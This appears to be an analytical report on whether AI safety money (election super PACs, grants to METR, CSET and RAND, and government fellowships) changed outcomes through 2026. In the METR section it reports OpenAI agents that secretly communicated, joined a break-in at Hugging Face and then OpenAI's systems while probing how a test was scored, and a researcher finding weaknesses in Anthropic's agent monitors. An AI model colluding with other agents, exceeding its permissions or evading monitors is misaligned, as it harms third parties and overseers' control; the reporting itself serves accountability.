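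AI groups' overall primary record looks much better than these cases suggest. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters, according to CNBC. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. But Kovacevich notes that AI groups usually support incumbents, who nearly always win.

### The November results

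Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, with estimates ranging from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

The table shows each group's most prominent races, excluding Leading the Future's safe seats. It draws on Gage and on White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. When a group opposed a candidate, that candidate's loss counts as a success. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group on the industry side.

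| Group | Candidates who won | Candidates who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, supporting | Moskowitz (D) | Graham, Flint, Buckhout (R) |
| Alliance for a Better Future, supporting | None | Collins, Rogers, Hinson, Marshall (R) |
| Public First, supporting | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener (D); Ricketts (R) | De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer (R) |
| Public First, opposing | None | Evans (R) |
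| Tomorrow Together, opposing | None | Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden, Bresnahan (R) |
| Guardrails Alliance, opposing | None | Husted, Flint, Feely, Buckhout (R); Gomez (D) |

A candidate's party predicted the result far better than the AI money did. Among the Republicans in the table, eleven of the twelve that AI groups supported lost, as did all ten that they opposed. Three Republicans are in both counts because one group supported them and another opposed them. All four Democrats that Public First supported won, but only one of its five Republicans did, as one would expect if its support made no difference.

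Observers disagree about which races were competitive. Gage says Leading the Future lost all three it entered, but she also lists Jared Moskowitz's Florida district separately from the group's safe seats, and there a Democrat it supported beat a Republican supported by Public First. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts South Carolina as the network's only competitive race. On the other side, Scott Wiener's San Francisco seat was never likely to go to a Republican. Some of the money in the table was for primaries. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican nomination in Alabama. He won it, but then lost in a district redrawn to favour his party.

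### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future and Public First resemble Fairshake, a network of super PACs that the cryptocurrency industry built to reward friendly politicians and punish hostile ones. After the 2026 elections, a Fairshake spokesman said it had supported winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counted slightly differently and found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

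Fairshake was nearly certain to win 74 of its 92 races, so it could have lost every competitive race and still reported a success rate of 80 percent. Backing more candidates in safe seats would raise that rate without changing who sits in Congress. Measured by dollars, its record was much weaker, since about half of the $154.5 million it spent supported candidates who lost. This was largely because of the Ohio Senate race, where crypto groups spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and Brown won.

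Even in competitive races, a win rate has to be compared with how many races the candidates would have won without the money. If Fairshake's candidates had even odds in all 18 of its competitive races, they would have been expected to win nine anyway, so ten wins would be no evidence of an effect. If they had started as slight underdogs, ten wins might be a good result.

White's count combines crypto and AI groups. As of the morning after the election, the side these groups supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result, and $74.7 million had gone to the losing side. Most of that sum was the Ohio money, so the total is weak evidence of how AI groups did.

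### Did safety money win?

The populist groups have the best-looking record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. That makes ten candidates in total, not the 11 some people have counted, because both groups targeted Jon Husted of Ohio.

The defeat of all six of Tomorrow Together's targets is weak evidence that its spending worked, because the races were not independent. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and, as Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. If the races had been independent and each target had an even chance of losing, all six would lose only one time in 64. But if a national swing that size gave each target a 90 percent chance of losing, all six would lose more than half the time even without outside spending. The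 90 percent figure is invented, but the true figure must have been high.

The groups also chose their races. Tomorrow Together opposed Republicans in a year when the president's party was struggling, and it could avoid those who looked secure. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, is the result that the national swing explains least well, but it was one close race, and Guardrails Alliance was not the only influence on it. A better test would compare how far similar districts with and without safety money moved towards the Democrats since 2024. A dozen or so districts would probably be too few to detect an effect unless it were large, and field experiments have found that campaign contact barely changes votes in general elections.

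Voters may have rewarded the safety groups' positions even if the groups' money did little. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85* that more people cited other factors, including corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, and they consider AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

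AI scored much lower in polls that made people pick one issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3 percent called AI the country's most important problem. These findings are compatible with the exit poll, because a voter can count AI as a major factor along with several others. Few of those voters would have switched parties over it. Hashim and colleagues think AI mattered mostly by adding to worries about jobs, electricity bills and corruption, which already favoured Democrats.

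Data centres were the one AI issue on which many people voted directly. The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. This is strong evidence of public opposition to data centres, but a voter who doesn't want one nearby may have no opinion about safety tests for AI models.

### Allies, threats and attention

Political money can win access to lawmakers as well as seats. Public First can now expect a hearing from Wiener, who wrote California's first bill on the safety of advanced AI, and from Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, also spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in his primary. If safety money got anyone elected, it is more likely to have done so in a primary like that than in a general election in a year that favored Democrats. But neither man has had time to change a federal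 law, and Wiener cared about AI safety long before the campaign.

Spending can also frighten politicians who never become targets. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future attacked Bores in large part to warn other politicians not to push for regulation without the industry's consent. The network's ads support his view that it was trying to influence politicians more than voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another calling Gober, the Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Such ads do little to persuade the public about AI, but they remind winning candidates that the network helped them.

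Some signs before November suggested that the threat worked. Leicht reports that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a position on AI, and Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a prediction that many would find it "easier to say nothing." Others were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and won his race for the state senate in June. Nobody has counted the bills that politicians chose not to introduce, so the size of the effect is unknown.

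The threat from the industry's super PACs is probably weaker now. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear them less after the losses in November, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future disagrees and says it is preparing for 2028. The safety side also makes threats. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran ads against Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, over a draft bill that combined safety rules with preemption. Leicht worries that such ads will scare off politicians who care about safety but would accept a compromise.

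Public discussion of AI grew regardless of what the super PACs intended. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about AI or about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, and cites estimates that they cost about $60 million. By its count, Democrats and their allies had run only two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and has an interest in reporting a high number, but Democratic campaigns probably wouldn't have paid for so many ads if their own polling had shown no benefit.

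The cause of the increase is harder to identify. The fight over Bores attracted national coverage. Guardrails Alliance attacked Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and one of the ads in Tech Oversight's collection criticised her for her support from an AI super PAC. Anger about data centres was spreading at the same time, with little help from safety groups. Most of the ads linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption. An exception was a Montana campaign ad in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction.

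## Grant histories: what followed AI safety funding

Most AI safety money goes to organisations rather than election campaigns, and a few of those organisations are old enough to have a track record. The cases below are METR, which tests AI companies' models; two research centres that advised the US government; and the advocacy groups behind several state AI laws. Payments, publications and votes are public, but the claim that one led to the next is usually an inference.

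### METR and access to AI companies

METR started as ARC Evals, a small project inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit run by the safety researcher Paul Christiano. By 2023 ARC Evals was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether AI models could copy themselves onto new servers and earn the money to keep running. Beth Barnes led the project, with advice from Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. In December 2023 it became an independent nonprofit called METR.

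OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR access before it had much money. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced the grant more than a year after the work with the two companies had begun, so the grant can't explain the original access. Personal ties may have helped, since Christiano and Barnes had both worked at OpenAI and Karnofsky had joined its board as part of a 2017 grant. It may also have helped that hardly anyone else was offering such tests.

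In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR describes those early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. They were not audits. METR had no right to publish its findings, nobody formally expected the results to affect a release, and METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation.

Later donations paid for staff and helped METR stay independent. In an appeal for funds, Barnes explained that METR had to compete for researchers with AI companies, whose salaries were rising fast. In the six months to mid-August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments. The donors it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Longview's pooled funds, but not Coefficient Giving. METR takes no money from AI companies. It used to be open to donations from some of their employees but now refuses those too. It still relies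 on free use of the companies' models.

Funding and access to unreleased models probably reinforce each other. The *Progress Report* (2026) that METR wrote for donors presents its study of such models as work that their support made possible. But good access makes it easier to raise money, so a donor may have given in 2026 as much because METR already had access as to help it get access.

The terms of that access have changed a good deal.

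| Work | What METR could examine | What companies could keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| Early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude | Too little for a proper evaluation | Everything |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Four companies' best internal models, including their raw reasoning | Their own non-public information |
| OpenAI investigation, July to August 2026 | About 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Non-public information, except the scope and terms of the work |
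| Anthropic research assessment, October 2026 | Non-public evidence on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Non-public information, though METR could disclose that redactions had occurred |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the companies had the right to approve the final text, but any of them could have dropped out partway through without the public learning of it. METR admits its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. For example, it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and were not particularly relevant to its main assessment.

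Around the same time, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. If Anthropic fixed them, this is the most direct example in this section of a donation making an AI system safer.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises but invited the team back twice, for six days in total. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the transcripts, the number available to them rose from about 285 to about 1,300. They also spoke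 in depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigation corrected the public account of the attack. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* says its writer had believed the agents were after the answers to a test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI also published its own report, which drew partly on METR's work. OpenAI might have corrected the mistake without METR, but readers would have had only the company's word for it.

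METR got much less than it had asked for. In July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said that outside investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In August it could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. The agreed scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems and the company's planned fixes. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents mainly running a model that had taken part in the attack to analyse it.

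OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. METR writes that, apart from the cuts the report mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also writes that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. One reader on the forum LessWrong argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could cut the text and refuse access next time. Another thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's version.

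It is harder to show that the investigation changed anyone's decisions. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he was responding to OpenAI's own account of the incident. A bipartisan House bill to require independent security audits came only days after OpenAI first disclosed the break-in, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. That was weeks before METR published its findings.

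The investigators gained access to lawmakers. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists METR researcher Ajeya Cotra as a speaker at a briefing for senators on September 16, and METR's president gave the Senate written testimony two weeks later. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI about restrictions on the independent investigators, so the limits on METR's access had become a political issue. But no federal law had followed by the November election, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) had suggested in September that the chances of one were remote.

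Companies moved faster. In September, AI companies that signed an accord with the White House pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic probably chose METR because of METR's earlier work, but the break-in and government pressure might have led companies to accept some outside evaluator anyway.

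Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few people, some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives some support to both sides. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. As a result, readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning.

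### Policy research, chips and the 2023 executive order

In January 2019 Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Much of its early work was about computer chips. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET pointed out that China could build advanced chip factories only with equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. If those countries stopped selling the equipment, China would have to keep importing chips, and the exporters could refuse to supply particular users, such as China's military.

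In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chipmaking equipment and the most advanced AI chips. The equipment rules closely resemble what CSET had proposed. The chip rules went further, covering buyers throughout China instead of selected ones. Khan and Matheny had both left CSET for the White House while the policy was taking shape, so it is impossible to separate the influence of the research from that of the people who had done it.

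The government was already moving toward these controls. The first Trump administration had pressed the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and in 2020 it cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology. A federal commission on AI recommended tighter equipment controls in 2021, though Matheny was one of its members. The government would probably have imposed the controls without CSET, perhaps later or with more technical mistakes. People also dispute whether the controls made AI safer, since slowing Chinese developers does not make any developer more careful.

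Matheny became chief executive of RAND, a much older research institute, in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. It cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting.

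This evidence is stronger than the evidence for CSET because it shows that the funded organisation was involved in drafting the order. It does not show what the order would have contained without that involvement. The leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release, so the administration already cared about the subject. RAND may have helped as lobbyists do in Hall and Deardorff's theory, by doing technical work for officials who shared its aims but were short of staff.

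President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reporting regular, and METR had commented on it, but the department never completed the rule. The institute that the Biden administration set up to test AI models survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The chip controls have also outlasted Biden's presidency, in altered form. They had bipartisan support from the start, which may explain their survival better than anything a funder did.

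### State laws and the moratorium

California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm. Outside groups can formally sponsor a bill in California, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were Encode, Economic Security Action California and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. The grants and the sponsorship are on record, but any link between them is inferred, because the nonprofit and its lobbying arm are legally separate.

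The legislature passed the bill over the opposition of OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California members of Congress. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Polls conflicted, depending on who had paid for them and how the questions described the bill, so they gave Governor Gavin Newsom little guidance. He vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people were using them in risky ways.

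Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. It has no audit or shutdown requirement. Encode and Economic Security Action California, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, also sponsored this one, together with the Secure AI Project. But since the veto, a panel of academics appointed by Newsom had recommended similar transparency rules, and Anthropic had endorsed the bill.

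Most of the leading developers had published safety plans by then, which made SB 53 easier to accept. METR helped start that practice by proposing in 2023 that companies commit in advance to stronger safeguards as their models became more capable. By February 2025 it could list published policies from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR's work may therefore have helped a law that other groups sponsored. Much of SB 53 made an existing practice compulsory, so it changed the companies' behaviour less than its text suggests.

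New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Encode campaigned for the bill, but its co-author, Alex Bores, may not have needed much help from advocates to write it, since he has a computer science degree and used to work in the technology industry.

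In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation had campaigned against it, but so had 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and many child-safety and musicians' groups. Leicht calls the alliance "almost impossibly broad". Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a weaker version with the moratorium's main backer, then abandoned the deal and led the effort to remove the moratorium entirely.

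The contest was closer than the 98-vote margin makes it look. Republicans held 53 seats, so the moratorium was sure to fail once four of them joined the 47 Democrats, and nearly all the others then voted against it too. Safety groups mattered a great deal if they won over one or two of the first four, but they made no difference to the vote if Blackburn and three colleagues would have objected regardless. The groups were also defending existing policy, which is usually easier than changing it.

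### The Trahan-Obernolte draft

In 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented a nearly 300-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Leicht, it would have turned the most ambitious state rules for advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

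Prominent safety groups rejected the draft because of the preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads against Trahan that linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, but did not discuss the draft's safety rules. One ad ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht liked the draft but regards the decision to oppose it as reasonable. He thinks the groups expect a better offer later, as public concern grows and states pass more laws. He also sees them as dependent on the alliance that defeated the moratorium, most of whose members, including labour unions and child-safety groups, would never give up state laws in return for rules on catastrophic risk. A safety group that accepted the deal might have had no allies in the next fight.

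The case for the draft is that its safety gains were real and would have applied nationwide. Federal rules could bind developers that California and New York cannot regulate, and a better-funded testing centre could start work immediately.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely a better law is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existing state laws are worth 20 points of safety, the draft is worth 60 after subtracting what preemption would remove, and a future federal law without the trade would be worth 100. If the draft would certainly pass, blocking it makes sense only if the better law has more than an even chance, because 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. The required chance is higher if serious harm could occur during the wait, and lower if the draft would probably have failed anyway.

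Leicht thinks it almost certainly would have failed. If so, the campaign did little direct harm to safety and mainly affected what politicians will be willing to propose next. The Democratic victories in November may have improved the chances of a better law, but it would still need 60 votes in the Senate and either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Even if the ads did scare off cosponsors, a funder would have to decide whether the draft was better than waiting before counting the loss of cosponsors as progress on safety. An evaluation that recorded only whether the group achieved its goal would give the same score whether the draft was better or worse than waiting.

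### What grant histories can establish

A history can show a plausible path from a grant to a decision, and its dates can rule some paths out, as they do for METR's August report and the House bill on audits. But none of these histories can show what would have happened without the money, because there is no comparison case, such as a California with the same governor and companies but no Center for AI Safety.

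How successful a grant looks also depends on when it is assessed. At the end of 2023, the grants to RAND looked very successful, but by February 2025 the reporting rules were gone. SB 1047 was a defeat in October 2024, but a year later it looked like the first draft of a law. A funder that reviewed both efforts at the end of 2024 would have rated the RAND grants too high and the work on SB 1047 too low.

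A large enough set of grants will also include some that seem to have succeeded only by coincidence. Manifund counts 189 grants made in 2025 by Coefficient's main AI fund alone. If each had a 3 percent chance of being followed by a welcome decision it did not influence, about six would look like successes. Grantees and funders have good reason to publicize those six. Opponents of AI safety groups repeat such stories too, because a story about a think tank writing a president's order helps them warn about its donors. Hardly anybody writes about the fellowships that achieved nothing or the policy papers that no official opened.

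Later results seldom expose false stories about grants because, as Campos and Schiff observe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the movement gets little feedback on which strategies work. A fairer history would follow every grant a funder made in a given year, including those since forgotten, and would use predictions the funder wrote down before the results came in.

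## Career records: AI safety specialists in government

Saif Khan and Jason Matheny moved from CSET, a grant-funded research centre, to the White House while the Biden administration was working out its chip controls. Placement programmes try to bring about such moves. Donors pay a specialist's salary for a year or two, and a government office gets someone it could not have afforded or might never have found. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and a smaller nonprofit, TechCongress, does the same with technologists. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a newer programme for specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. It started with money from Coefficient Giving.

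### How a fellowship works

Horizon pays the fellows, so they cost the host office little or nothing. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for ordinary fellows and at least $190,000 for senior ones. Each fellow also gets $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. An ordinary fellow can cost Horizon up to $153,000 in the first year.

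Horizon's fellows and their host organizations choose each other. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works. They then talk to government offices and think tanks, and Horizon funds a placement if both the fellow and the host agree to it. The fellow and host also decide what the fellow will work on. Some fellows spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress or a federal agency.

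The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job advert from early 2026, reports more than 80 fellows in full-time placements since 2022. By July, *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) described a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Horizon says on the job site Rise that over 90 percent of alumni went on to full-time roles. However, it deliberately selects people who are willing to work for government salaries in the long run, and many of them would probably have entered policy without Horizon.

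Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* uses tax filings to identify $30.1 million in grants to the institute from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest funder was Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which gave $11.8 million. The next two, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave about $14 million between them. Both manage donor-advised funds, so the filings do not reveal whose money it was.

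### Horizon's independence and the chip bills

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions and turns down donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. Some early fellows worked on subjects far from AI catastrophe, including one who helped the health department run its free COVID test and mask programme.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* looked at fellows whose work was closer to the funders' interests. Many effective altruists support restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee mentioned work "supporting export controls". Another fellow was posted to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and studied whether they could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both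 received offers to stay in government.

The paper also examined the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While hosting a Horizon fellow, the office wrote letters with Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying top chips. The Senate added it to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version in December.

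This reporting shows that some fellows worked on matters that Horizon's funders care about, but not that they changed anything. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. A senator who already worries about China has reason both to introduce a chip bill and to want a fellow who understands chips. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and a person close to Horizon told it that some fellows are sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism.

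Horizon told the Examiner that each fellow's work is "entirely driven by their host organization". Even if that is true, donors can affect what Congress works on without telling fellows what to write, because they choose which kinds of specialist to pay for. A free AI specialist makes AI work cheaper for an office, as lobbyists' help does in Hall and Deardorff's account, and no donor is offering the same office a free housing specialist.

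### Authority, information and trust

A government post can give its holder power in several ways. Formal authority allows an official to make binding decisions, such as hiring someone or refusing an export licence. People who write the drafts and collect the facts can shape decisions that others make. An adviser's view can also prevail if a superior trusts them, even if the adviser is junior.

AI safety specialists in government usually have little formal authority, as a 2024 appointment illustrates. That April, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to press reports a month earlier, some NIST staff were threatening to resign over Christiano's ties to effective altruism, but Raimondo had the authority to appoint him anyway. Christiano's job was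 to design and run tests of advanced AI models. Neither he nor the institute could have stopped a company from releasing a model that the tests showed was dangerous.

RAND's part in President Biden's 2023 executive order is the best-documented case of influence through drafting and information. Shortly before Biden signed the order, Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting that the institute's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action. Matheny had reason to flatter his staff, but he was speaking in private and before the order came out, so he was not claiming credit for a public success. RAND had no authority over either policy, and the officials who used its work could have ignored it.

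Ian Hogarth's appointment in Britain is the clearest case of trust as a resource. In April 2023 Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to build what he called God-like AI. Two months later Rishi Sunak's government made him chair of a new AI taskforce with £100 million and direct access to the prime minister, although he had never run a government body. Sunak presumably chose him partly for views like those in the essay, so it is hard to say how far Hogarth changed Sunak's mind. It is clearer that Sunak's trust let the taskforce recruit researchers quickly and let companies know that the prime minister cared about its work.

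### The American institute after Biden

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart. The companies took part voluntarily.

The US AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. The new administration left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris that month but did not close it. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement under which the institute would keep largely the same responsibilities. The administration dropped "safety" from the name in June, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from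 U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced a "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change, and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, took it as a sign of bipartisan support for the institute's core mission. An advocacy group has an incentive to describe a new administration's decision that way, but the centre did keep testing. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that the centre influenced a company's decision, since the fix followed directly from the testers' findings. However, the flaws were ordinary security holes, which OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to fix.

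By April 2026 CAISI had six technical teams and 17 tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*. Its priorities had changed more than its staff's skills. A presentation by NIST (2026) listed its focus areas as spreading American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and keeping American AI secure. Few of the people who campaigned for a safety institute in 2023 would have asked for one part of the centre's official mandate, which is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

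Then the centre lost two directors in about three months. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. While he was still onboarding, it picked Chris Fall instead (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall resigned in July (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in only on June 30, took over as acting head that month (ANSI, *Movers and Shakers*, 2026). He was still doing both jobs in November.

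The upheaval came while the centre's work was becoming more important. CyberScoop's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* called the centre a key hub for assessing threats from AI. The centre also has a role in the administration's voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Outsiders can't tell how large that role is, because the White House finalised the framework in August and, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, did not publish it.

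In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information, in which a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions were made. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They would gain no new legal powers, but they might be present when decisions are made.

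They might also find it harder to publish bad news. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre had stopped releasing its research and that members of Congress had been asking since August why it no longer published its safety reports on AI systems. Critics feared that the White House could soften or suppress findings the industry disliked, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, leaving officials able to brief the president but unable to put pressure on the president by informing the public.

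By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. It could still make voluntary agreements with companies, test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assess foreign systems and write guidance. Some of that guidance remained public, including a NIST draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. The centre's mandate does not let it require a test or delay a release.

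Congress could stop a commerce secretary from closing the centre at will by establishing it in law. Bill text from the House Science Committee (2026), dated June 22, would establish a similar centre within NIST. An earlier committee draft provided for a study of what further authority and funding such a centre should have. A law would do less to protect the centre's director. Burns lost the job within days, even though the centre stayed open.

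### The British institute

Hogarth's taskforce became the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Christiano had sat on the taskforce's advisory board before he joined the American institute, so the two bodies began with overlapping networks. After Sunak lost office in July 2024, the Labour government kept the institute and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security. Both countries dropped "safety" from the name within a few months of each other, but the British government went on supporting the work, and its institute did not go through a series of directors as the American one did.

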